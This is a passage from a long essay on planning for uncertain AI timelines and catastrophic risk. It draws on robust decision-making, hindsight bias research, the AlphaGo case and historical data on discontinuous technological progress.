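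Ord's first reason is that well-informed people still disagree. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly would by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median forecast of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Anyone with a narrow forecast has to believe that most equally informed people who disagree are wrong, and Ord thinks nobody is justified in being that confident.

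Ord's second reason is that the experts are less certain than their reputations suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of AI 2027, is considered a leading believer in early arrival. He thinks 2028 is the single most likely year for AI to become at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gives only a 27% chance that this will happen by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord imagines a sensible official hearing this and concluding that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. Ord thinks that summary understates how informative the distribution is but would mislead people less than "four years".

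Some of the spread comes from definitions, though, since Amodei, Erdil and Kokotajlo are forecasting different milestones, as Ord acknowledges. That weakens the first reason more than the second, because Kokotajlo's interval is wide even under a single definition.

Ord warns policymakers against two mistakes. The first is to treat uncertainty as permission to pick whichever credible date is most convenient. A mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't ignore the risk just because experts think an eruption is unlikely. The second is to wait until the uncertainty clears up. Ord expects that to happen only when the events are about to occur, too late for anything better than knee-jerk responses.

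Ord instead recommends a portfolio, in which governments, universities and civil society hedge against early arrival by giving it somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. He distinguishes this from betting on early arrival, which would leave too little effort for the other cases. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk are close to betting, and he wants more of them to take on projects that need five years or longer, such as founding research fields and training students. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, the leading companies, the US government and public opinion may all be different, so plans tailored to today's conditions may be useless by then.

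His example is a book, which needs about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at about one in five, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have with no deadline. Writing the book is still the better choice if the author's next-best project would deliver half as much value straight away.

That calculation depends heavily on the forecast. Someone with Kokotajlo's median of 2030 gives a better than even chance of arrival within five years, so the book would keep less than half of its value and the quick project would be the better choice. Ord also concedes that work on AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, which favours quick projects and can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. People who favour short-term work can add that a near future resembling the present is easier to plan for, and that much of their work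 would still be useful if AI came late. Ord's advice to hedge still holds despite these objections, but the right proportions depend on rough probabilities that his readers don't share.

### Anticipation and resilience

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, doubted that planners could usually get even that much information. In an encyclopedia article at Econlib, he and Adam Wildavsky divide safety strategies into anticipation, which means predicting and preventing harm, and resilience, which means recovering from harm and learning from it. Banning a dangerous drug is anticipation, while a pharmaceutical industry that can develop treatments for new diseases is a source of resilience.

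Anticipation requires people to know what will happen, when, and how to prevent it without making things worse. The Wildavskys call these demands "large, often impossibly so". Resilience requires less prediction but more general-purpose resources, such as wealth, knowledge, energy, communication and capable organisations. The Wildavskys argue that societies build up these resources through constant trial and error and that this makes everyone safer, citing the longer lives of people in rich countries as evidence.

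In his 1988 review of Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety*, Martin Katzman of Oak Ridge National Laboratory agreed that the claim about wealth holds on average but questioned whether it holds at the margin. He pointed out that people in relatively poor Utah lived longer than people in wealthier Nevada. He also thought good risk management needs both strategies. In his view, anticipation suits familiar technologies whose failures aren't catastrophic, while a general capacity to respond may work better for unfamiliar ones.

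Advanced AI is unfamiliar, which favours resilience. But trial and error works only if people survive the errors. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that if the slightest error could spread through a system and cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. According to the publisher's abstract of *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky also agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, although he thought resilience was usually better.

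Resilience helps with some AI hazards and not with others. A wave of AI-assisted fraud would hurt people, but banks could learn from it and adapt. A loss of human control over AI might be permanent, in which case nobody could use the lesson. Resilience also depends on wealth and capable organisations, which take years to build, although their builders don't need to know what they will face.

### Choosing what works tolerably across many futures

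Robust decision-making is a way to compare plans without first agreeing on probabilities. Lempert and Popper, who helped develop it, trace it to work at the RAND Corporation in the early 1990s on climate change and on how eastern European countries were moving to market economies. In such cases analysts could not agree on a model or assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes, a condition Lempert and Popper call deep uncertainty.

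Planners conventionally make a best estimate of the future and find the best plan for it. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, warns that relying on prediction can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous when the world is changing fast. In his method, analysts use computers to test each plan against a very large number of plausible futures, identify the conditions under which it fails, and revise it. They look for a plan that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives in every future, even if it is never the best. Lempert, Popper and Bankes, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, add that such plans are often adaptive, meaning that people change them as they learn more.

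In an invented example, a jump would cause a loss of 1,000 and may come early (in two years), later (in about eight years) or never. The planner has four options. Waiting costs nothing. A crash programme costs 500 and is ready in a year. A steady programme costs 300 and is ready in five years. A staged plan costs 100 now for the slow parts and another 250 once a sign of the jump appears. It averts all of the loss from a later jump but only 700 of the loss from an early one. The table gives each option's total cost, including any loss from the jump. An option's regret is its total cost minus that of the best option for the same future.

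| Option | Jump comes early | Jump comes later | No jump | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 700 |
| Crash programme | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Steady programme | 1,300 | 300 | 300 | 800 |
| Staged plan | 650 | 350 | 100 | 150 |

The staged plan is never the cheapest option, but its cost is always within 150 of the cheapest. On these numbers, the crash programme has a lower average cost than the staged plan only if the chance of an early jump is above 50%, and waiting does only if the chance of no jump is above 78%. Forecasters who disagree widely within those limits can still accept the same plan. Working out these limits is a better use of their time than arguing over a median date, because it shows them which disagreements would change the plan.

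The method still relies on judgment, because somebody has to choose which futures to include. Leaving one out has the same effect as calling it impossible, so the choice brings back the hidden probability judgments that Tetlock and colleagues complained about. The list will also omit any event that the people making it haven't imagined.

The staged plan also has a weakness, because it relies on officials noticing a sign and acting on it. If they miss it, and the first 100 achieves nothing by itself, the plan costs 1,100 in either future with a jump. Its largest regret then rises to 800, and the crash programme becomes the safest choice.

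### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for decades, thinks people will miss the sign. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who had students answer questionnaires in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded 10% of the time. When three students sat together, five of the eight groups neither reacted nor reported the smoke, even when it made them cough.

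Yudkowsky's explanation is that people look to each other to decide whether it is acceptable to be alarmed, and everyone sees calm faces. He adds that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, because most alarms are false. People still leave when it sounds because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

He argues that there will be signs of AGI's approach but none that settles whether it is near, because experts will always be able to dispute what an advance means. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for instance, researchers learned more about how easy chess was than about how near AGI was. He also expects people outside the leading project to judge how near AGI is by what they themselves know how to do, although the date depends on what the best-informed people know. Enrico Fermi, who oversaw the first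 nuclear chain reaction in 1942, had been 90% confident three years earlier that uranium couldn't sustain one.

Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel whose members agreed that AGI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One predicted that scores on Winograd schemas, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, would not rise from 50% to 60% to between 80% and 90%. Within months a paper reported scores of up to 70%, which was still consistent with the prediction. Yudkowsky argues that people who struggle to rule out any AI achievement within two years have little basis for confidence about ten.

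Fermi's story is no better as evidence than Rutherford's or Wilbur Wright's. The argument about the missing alarm is stronger, because it depends only on experts continuing to disagree, as they often have. Ord mentions a February 2026 *Nature* article arguing that the leading AI systems already count as AGI. He would set the bar higher but accepts that the matter is now debatable. If experts can't agree on whether AGI has arrived, they are unlikely to agree that it is two years away.

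As a test, Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine that everyone on Earth agreed that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within a certain number of years, and that some policy was the right response. If a person who hesitates now would readily act in that world, they are hesitating because of other people's opinions, and better evidence about the date won't help.

Yudkowsky's account of the smoke experiment suggests a remedy that he doesn't pursue. Fire alarms work because people install them and agree beforehand to leave when they ring. Capability thresholds could work the same way if governments and companies agreed on them now, even if crossing one were ambiguous evidence about AGI. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could write a convincing proposal of this kind, and expects the next proposal to contradict it. But people only have to be willing to act on an agreed threshold, which is easier to achieve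 than proof that AGI is near.

### The case against probabilities of AI catastrophe

The analysis so far assumes that planners can put at least rough numbers on the hazard. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject this assumption for the largest hazard, human extinction caused by AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that estimates of its probability are guesses that look like measurements. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a model or a personal track record, and they find that extinction estimates have none of the three.

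Estimating a probability from past cases requires a reference class, a set of similar events. A car insurer has data on millions of drivers, and its estimates might shift by 20% depending on which set of drivers it uses. For extinction by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is relevant to whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

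Forecasters can sometimes use models when they lack past cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid strike that ended a civilisation, but astronomers have data on thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from the relation between size and frequency. Physicists can estimate from nuclear tests how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Attempts to model AI have relied on the far shakier assumption that AGI needs about as much computation as a human brain, and they leave out the question of control.

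That leaves judgement. Participants in a months-long tournament in 2022 tried to persuade each other, but the median estimate of the probability of extinction by AI before 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Track records can't settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives an estimate below 1%. An organiser would need about a hundred million forecasts under logarithmic scoring, or a trillion under the Brier score, to have a 95% chance of the other forecaster scoring better.

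They also object on political grounds. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, and a sceptic doesn't have to accept "a forecaster said 10%" as one. Multiplying the probability by the size of the loss doesn't help, because if extinction counts as an almost unlimited loss, the break-even probability falls to nearly zero and any precaution seems justified. They compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager that one should believe in God because hell is infinitely bad. They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible, an idea they later developed into a programme of resilience.

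### Replies from people who use the estimates

Englander, commenting on the essay, objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be sure that restricting AI would be a mistake, and that policies should also have to make sense if the risk is high. The break-even example supports his objection. If a defence costs 300 and averts a loss of 1,000, declining to build it is right only if the probability is under 30%, so that decision also depends on an estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom. That is a fair rule for banning the release of open-weight models, but it gives much less reason to refuse money for backup systems, which restrict nobody.

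Hickman (2024), an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that numbers let people track how a risk changes. In December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Their forecast was 45% on 28 January and reached 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February, so an embassy that had decided to evacuate its staff at 60% would have had almost two weeks to do so. The example shows that forecasts of a unique event can be useful, but it is weak evidence that forecasts of extinction are, because it was a single success on a question answered within weeks, when troops were visibly massing on a border.

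Hickman also imagines a sceptic who puts the chance of extinction by AI at one in a million and a worrier who puts it at 10%. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises the extinction estimate to one in a thousand, while the worrier, who had given it 80%, barely moves. The sceptic's new estimate is too high, because those starting beliefs allow at most one in 10,000, even if every path to extinction runs through such an attack. But the mistake helps Hickman's case in one respect, because nobody could have caught it if the sceptic had said only "very unlikely".

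Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes a middle course. He imagines a player who has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The player might estimate the probability of a star at 1/3 from the visible sides, but the evidence only establishes that it is between 1/6 and 4/6. Lohn calls the lower bound the degree of belief and the upper bound the plausibility, and the gap between them measures the player's ignorance.

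Two forecasters who both give AI catastrophe a 25% probability may differ widely in how much they know. For one with no ignorance, belief and plausibility are both 25%. For one with almost complete ignorance, belief might be 0.1% and plausibility 99.7%. Lohn wants officials to ask how strong the evidence is on each side as well as for a probability. If a defence breaks even at 5%, the first forecast gives a clear reason to build it, but the second doesn't, because 5% lies between its belief and plausibility. Officials then have to decide whether to require evidence of danger or evidence of safety, a choice that Lohn's mathematics doesn't settle.

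### Deciding what to build first

Narayanan and Kapoor accept some forecasting. They think forecasters can earn trust by predicting AI milestones, such as test scores or effects on employment, although they warn that a high exam score may be a poor guide to effects in the real world. For many decisions, planners need forecasts of such milestones.

Suppose a government has one team of engineers and two defences worth building, each of which would take the team two years. One protects power stations against AI systems that find software flaws, and the other protects public buildings against pathogens designed with AI. Whichever defence the team builds second will be missing in years three and four. If the flaw-finding capability has a 30% chance of arriving in those two years, the pathogen-design capability has a 10% chance, and either would cause 1,000 units of damage without a defence, then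 the expected damage is 300 units from leaving the power stations until second and 100 from leaving the public buildings until second, so the engineers should start with the power stations.

General resilience and a wide probability distribution over AGI's arrival date don't help the engineers choose which defence to build first, because both defences are worth building by every test. But they don't need precise dates to choose. When the losses are equal, they only need to know which capability is more likely to arrive in years three and four. If a pathogen attack would cause a loss of 5,000 instead of 1,000, doing the buildings second has an expected loss of 500, and it becomes better to do them first.

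## Experiments on hindsight

What officials build next also depends on how they understand the last surprise. Officials who think it was obvious in advance will blame whoever ignored the signs and hire better analysts, while those who think nobody could have seen it coming are more likely to pay for general resilience. If Taleb is right that people explain black swans afterwards as though they had been predictable, officials will lean towards blame. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied a milder version of this claim called hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overstate how likely it looked beforehand.

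### Readers who knew the ending

Baruch Fischhoff introduced the standard experiment in 1975. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original article, describes how about 370 students in Israel read 150-word accounts of unfamiliar events. The events were the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and two psychotherapy cases. Each account had four possible endings. One group was not told which ending had happened. Four other groups each read a final sentence that presented a different ending as the true one, so three of those four groups were misled. Everyone then estimated the probability of all four endings.

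These are the average estimates for the war, from groups of 20 English-speaking students:

| Ending | Readers told no ending | Readers told this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true ending) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, and the reported ending seemed more likely in all of them, by 10.8 percentage points on average. But only 2.1% of the readers who had learned an ending called it certain, so the effect is weaker than Taleb's description suggests.

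The readers also rated, from one to seven, how much each detail in the account had mattered. One detail was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses." In a Hebrew-speaking class, students told that the British had won rated this higher, at 5.78 on average, than students told that the Gurkhas had won, who averaged 4.11.

These shifts aren't necessarily mistakes, because an outcome is evidence about how likely it was. If someone draws two red balls and two blue ones from an urn, putting each back, and then draws another blue, they have reason to think the chance of blue was a little over 50% all along. Likewise, someone who learns that the British won can infer that they were stronger than the account implied.

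Fischhoff's next two experiments ruled out this defence. He told 80 students an ending and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Knowing the ending still raised the probability they gave it by 9.2 points. He asked another 94 to guess what students who hadn't been told an ending had answered, and those who knew an ending overestimated its probability by 8.7 points. Both questions were about what uninformed people would say, so knowing the ending should have made no difference.

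### Students who misremembered their own predictions

Unlike readers of a short account, the Israeli students studied in *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) had earlier opinions to defend. Before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, they estimated the probability of fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao Zedong or an agreement on a joint space programme. Between two weeks and several months later, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to recall those probabilities and reconstruct any they had forgotten. Just under 120 students did so, and also said which events they believed had happened.

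About three quarters of the participants tended to remember giving events they believed had happened a higher probability than they really had. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. For events they believed had not happened, only 57% tended to remember giving a lower probability than they really had, which could be due to chance.

According to the researchers' fitted lines, students who had originally given an event a 20% chance typically remembered giving it about 61% if they believed it had happened and about 20% if they believed it hadn't. The 61% figure is only approximate because some of the data points behind it rest on five or fewer judgments.

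The students' memories also understated how often events they had thought unlikely took place. By their own account, 10% of the events they had given no chance took place, as did 16% of those they had given a 5% chance. But they remembered giving a probability below 30% to hardly any of the events that took place.

Fischhoff and Beyth describe a decision-maker who gave an event a 30% chance, was unprepared when it happened, and remembers having said 50%. That person may resolve to be ready for anything with a 50% chance, and will then be unprepared again when the next 30% event occurs. A government can make the same mistake about a jump in AI capability. If its officials remember more or less expecting a jump that they had barely considered, they will conclude that they failed to act on a good forecast, when they never had one. According to a text from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence,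 intelligence analysts rarely appear, or allow themselves to appear, very surprised by events.

### How strong the effect is

*The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. The two results roughly agree, because a correlation of 0.17 is equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.39 means that a random person who knows the outcome rates it as more likely than a random person who doesn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

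The average effect may overstate hindsight bias in accounts of real technology, because Guilbault and colleagues found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, than for real events and case histories.

Recent attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, ran it with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60. They also repeated a 1977 study in which people judged the results of scientific experiments, for which *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, gives an effect of 0.40 among 608 people. But Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference in a preregistered replication with 431 Brazilians. When they pooled all their comparisons, the effect was 0.12. FORRT's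 *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists another failed replication from 2024, but the entry is worded so much like Seda and colleagues' paper that both may describe the same data.

Most of the evidence still supports a real effect of modest size. One failed replication can't outweigh about a hundred studies, although journals may have been more willing to publish studies that found an effect. The Brazilian result is a good reason not to assume that everyone who explains a past event shows hindsight bias.

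There is also less evidence than one might expect that hindsight bias makes people overconfident about the future, which is the effect that would most worry a follower of Taleb. In their review *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) cite an experiment in which people led into hindsight bias about horse races became more confident and more willing to place similar bets. But in a doctoral dissertation, *Hindsight and Numeric Confidence*, Silverstein (2025) says that researchers had long speculated about such a link without any empirical evidence. Part of the bias may be a by-product of useful learning. According to *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, Groß and colleagues found in 2023 that people who learned the true values for some objects misremembered their earlier guesses but also made better estimates for new objects.

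### What reduces it

*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a retrospective on Fischhoff's article and the work that followed, concludes that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect on it, but that helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might reduce it.

To reduce hindsight bias, Roese and Vohs recommend asking people to explain how other outcomes could have happened. In a 1988 experiment, physicians considered several possible diagnoses for a patient and then learned which one was correct. Those who had to give a reason for each diagnosis showed less hindsight bias than those who didn't, though they still showed some. Asking for two or three alternatives works best. People asked for ten find the task hard, and may conclude from this that nothing else could have happened.

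It is unclear how well attempts to reduce hindsight bias work in general. Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it, perhaps because their analysis pooled useful methods with useless ones. They also found no benefit from expertise, whereas the 1991 analysis had found some. Roese and Vohs think expertise helps mainly where people get quick and clear feedback, as weather forecasters do. Experts who forecast the arrival of AGI get almost no such feedback.

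### Why the date on a forecast matters

These experiments show that people overrate how predictable the past was, but they don't show that any event was unpredictable. Readers who didn't know how the Gurkha war ended gave a British victory a 34% chance. Knowing that the British had won raised the figure to 57%, but even the readers who didn't know thought it the most likely of the four possible outcomes. People may exaggerate how foreseeable an event was even when others had predicted it on the record.

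Fischhoff could measure the exaggeration only because he had estimates from people who didn't know the outcome. Historians of a real surprise often have no such estimates, and then neither a follower of Taleb nor an opponent can prove whether later explanations exaggerate. A dated forecast gives both sides something to check, so forecasts are useful even to people who distrust them. The Nixon study contains good evidence for Taleb's side, since events that the students had called impossible happened one time in ten, and nobody would know this if the students had not written their forecasts down.

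Hindsight can also distort people's memory of when they became confident. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment in which people watched short sequences of events and repeatedly estimated the chance of a particular ending. Afterwards they correctly remembered how their confidence had grown, but thought each increase had come earlier than it did. The sequences lasted less than a minute, so it is a guess that the same happens over years. If it does, people who became convinced in 2023 that AI would soon transform the economy may sincerely remember having thought so in 2020.

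Writing a forecast down helps against hindsight bias only if somebody later looks it up instead of relying on memory. In the Nixon study, students who had made predictions misremembered them about as often as other students misjudged what they would have predicted. Blank, Bernstein and colleagues, in *Preregistration and hindsight bias*, tested a similar idea on scientists, many of whom now register their predictions before collecting data. Rubin, in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, reports that among 351 people presenting posters at conferences, those who had registered their predictions found their results about as expected as those who hadn't (a correlation of −0.01).

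A document written before an event can still mislead if people choose it afterwards. The old microbiology textbooks that Tetlock and colleagues cite on COVID-19 are a fair answer to the charge of hindsight, because their writers couldn't have known what would happen in 2020. But people who quote those textbooks after the pandemic have little reason to include warnings about hazards that never arrived. A fairer test would take every warning in the same textbooks, or every risk on a government's list from one year, and count how many came true.

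If that search turns up a dated warning with a probability attached, critics have a case that officials ignored it. If it turns up only descriptions of the hazard, the event was foreseeable, but no forecast gave its date. Finding nothing is some evidence that nobody had imagined the event, though people may have thought of it without writing it down. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter on the missed signs before Pearl Harbor, which looked "crystal clear" afterwards but had conflicting meanings at the time. She concluded that plans have to work without certainty, which is close to Taleb's advice.

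### Checking the story of AlphaGo

Nobody appears to have published a controlled study of hindsight about AI progress, but anyone can compare later explanations of an AI milestone with what people wrote before it. A good case is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one in March 2016.

People usually explain AlphaGo's win by the program's design. Go has too many possible positions for a computer to search them all, so AlphaGo used neural networks, trained on human games and on games against itself, to suggest promising moves and judge positions. This explanation makes the result sound like the natural consequence of progress in neural networks.

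In May 2014 *Wired* asked Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs of the time, when a machine would beat a top professional without a handicap. He said maybe ten years, and added that he didn't like making predictions. His estimate was about eight years too long. In December 2014 a group that included future members of the AlphaGo team published a paper on a neural network that picked the same move as an expert player in 55% of positions. So a central part of the later explanation of AlphaGo's win was in print fifteen months before the match. But Coulom had answered before the paper came out, so his answer can't show what well-informed people expected after reading it.

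The method that helped the physicians also works here. Before the match, Lee predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. If he had been right, commentators could have explained that result just as easily, by saying that machines still lacked human intuition about the whole board. The 2014 network would then look like a minor result, just as the British officers' caution mattered less to readers who thought the Gurkhas had won.

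On this evidence, researchers had imagined a victory like AlphaGo's but didn't know when it would come. They had worked towards it for decades, and at least one leading expert misjudged the timing. We can't tell from the record how surprised the field as a whole should have been, because that would require probabilities from many people, and "maybe ten years" is too vague to score. The prediction about Winograd schemas that Yudkowsky recorded is more useful because anyone can check it against published results without asking what the forecaster meant.

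## Historical data on sudden technological progress

AlphaGo's win is a single case that people remember because it surprised them. Finding out how often technology jumps ahead of its past trend requires counting the smooth trends as well as those with jumps. AI Impacts tried to do this for 38 trends in about 21 areas, including building heights and the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

### Choosing trends and measuring jumps

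AI Impacts started from about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. Some came from people who answered questions on Facebook and Quora or claimed a bounty, and others came from searching Google Images for graphs with sudden rises. AI Impacts had no formal procedure for choosing among them. It took cases one at a time and dropped those without usable data. At the end of 2019, it still had about fifty suggestions to start or finish.

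One suggestion could lead to several measures. For cotton gins, which remove the seeds from cotton, the team could look at pounds cleaned per worker per day, the cost of cleaning a dollar's worth of cotton, or the number of injured workers. The team ruled out measures that someone had constructed to contain a jump and measures that nobody tries to improve, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.

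For each new record, the researchers estimated the trend from the earlier records. They used a straight line unless the records curved upwards, favoured an exponential in doubtful cases, and rarely tried any other shape. They calculated the yearly rate from only two records, the latest one and the one that began the current period of growth.

One example is superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 0.41 kelvin a year until 1987, when a ceramic known as YBCO beat the previous year's record by nearly 60 kelvin. At the old rate, that increase would have taken about 141 years instead of one, so the discontinuity is 140 years.

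A jump of more than a century's progress at the previous rate counts as "large". The researchers calculated that the Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead, but they didn't call that jump "robust" because the record for the tallest structure had barely moved since the pyramids, so there was no clear trend to compare it with.

### Ten events and how often they happen

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the ten events that produced a large and robust jump on at least one measure.

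| Event | Year | Measure | Size in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
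| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive energy per weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBCO superconductor | 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

Another five events caused robust jumps of between ten years and a century. A further 48 beat the best-guess trend by at least ten years, but those trends were too unclear for this to be remarkable. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. (Grace counts 37 trends in her opening but 38 in her summary.)

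The average trend had such a jump in 0.1% of its years, a figure that weights every trend equally regardless of length. AI Impacts puts the rate across all trends' years combined at about 0.02%, which is lower because some trends include thousands of years with poor data. Large, robust jumps made up only 1.4% of new records in the average trend but accounted for 14% of its progress. A forecaster who always expected the next record to stay near the trend would have been right almost every time but would have missed that 14%.

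The sizes of the jumps also look fat-tailed. Of the 88 jumps of at least ten years, counting an event once for each trend it broke, 39 exceeded a century. If the sizes followed a Pareto distribution, its tail index would be about 0.35, and the mean is finite only when the index is above 1. Part of this comes from measuring jumps in years of progress at the previous rate, since a tiny improvement can equal centuries of progress when a record is hardly moving. Rouen Cathedral counts as a large jump, though in 1876 it was only about four metres taller than the tallest structure then standing.

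### How far the counts depend on the researchers' choices

The 32% figure does not estimate how often an ordinary technology jumps, because the researchers went looking for jumps. They acknowledge this and describe their rates as a loose upper bound for similar trends, though they may also have missed some jumps because they studied many trends for only part of their history.

The choice of measure matters just as much. The 1858 telegraph cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The researchers timed a 140-character message and found a jump equal to two thousand years of earlier progress, but they would have found no progress if they had timed a long report.

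Jumps were more common in trends that tracked features of products, such as the size of ships. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. The three trends closest to overall value, such as the real price of books, had none, though Grace warns that these were hard to measure. AI Impacts gives a reason to expect this pattern. If guns became a hundred times more useful at a certain bullet speed, makers would spend nearly a hundred times as much to reach it, so bullet speed would jump while value for money barely changed.

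Even a measure that sounds close to value can leave out what matters most, and nuclear weapons seem to be an example. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the cost of an early atomic bomb at about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 dollars, excluding development, compared with about $10,500 for TNT itself. So there was no clear gain in explosive power per dollar, but there was an important change that this measure missed, because one aircraft could now destroy a city.

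A less obvious weakness is that the results depend on the assumed shape of the trend. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* gives the record speed across the Atlantic as 174 knots in 1938, 288 in 1945 and about 10,000 in 1957, with the first intercontinental missile. If the trend is a straight line through the two earlier records, the missile came almost 600 years early. (AI Impacts starts its line slightly earlier and gets about 500.) If the trend is instead constant percentage growth through the same two records, the missile came about 37 years early. The same change reduces the figure for the superconductor from 140 years to about 33. With percentage growth in every trend, five of the ten events drop below a century: the missile, the superconductor, the second telegraph, the Paris Gun and the George Washington Bridge.

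The researchers used straight lines because those records didn't visibly curve upwards. They already treated the explosives trend as exponential, and the jump for nuclear weapons stayed above 3,000 years under each alternative they tried. But the size of Royal Navy warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and if ships in general followed that curve, the *Great Eastern*'s 400-year jump shrinks to between 11 and 13 years. So the data are good evidence that very large departures from a trend sometimes happen, but weak evidence for any particular count of them.

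Early records are also poor. Two little-known cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, look like jumps of more than a thousand years each, probably because nobody has good records of earlier machines. Grace expected further corrections to the data, but would have been surprised if the list of ten gained or lost more than three entries.

### Three jumps and the warning they gave

A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed. By Grace's rough calculation, a missile needs about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at its narrowest. A missile slow enough to represent less than a century of progress at the previous rate would have fallen into the sea within 300 kilometres. Rocket speeds had been rising faster than aircraft speeds, but rockets couldn't affect the transatlantic speed record until they could cross the ocean, so the record was bound to jump when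 they did.

Grace concludes that someone watching both trends could plausibly have predicted the jump. The trend in the record wouldn't have helped, because until 1957 the record contained only ships and aircraft. An analyst had to follow the newer technology while it was still too limited to compete. Transatlantic flight had developed in the same way. The Wright brothers' first aircraft was about as fast as an ocean liner but couldn't cross an ocean. The first nonstop transatlantic flight, in 1919, averaged four times the speed of the fastest liner.

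Grace made this argument long after the event and cites nobody who made it in the 1950s, so hindsight may have made the jump look easier to foresee than it was. However, the Soviet engineers who built the first successful intercontinental missile had originally planned for 13,000 knots, so its speed did not surprise them.

The effectiveness of explosives, relative to the same weight of TNT, rose from about 0.5 to about 2 over a little more than a thousand years, then jumped to about 4,500 with nuclear weapons in 1945. Nobody could have predicted that jump by extrapolating the earlier trend. A reader commenting on the LessWrong essay *observed patterns around major technological advancements* argued that before the bomb nobody would even have thought to plot this trend, and that doing so now is "mistaking hindsight for wisdom". This seems right as an objection to forecasting from the explosives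 trend.

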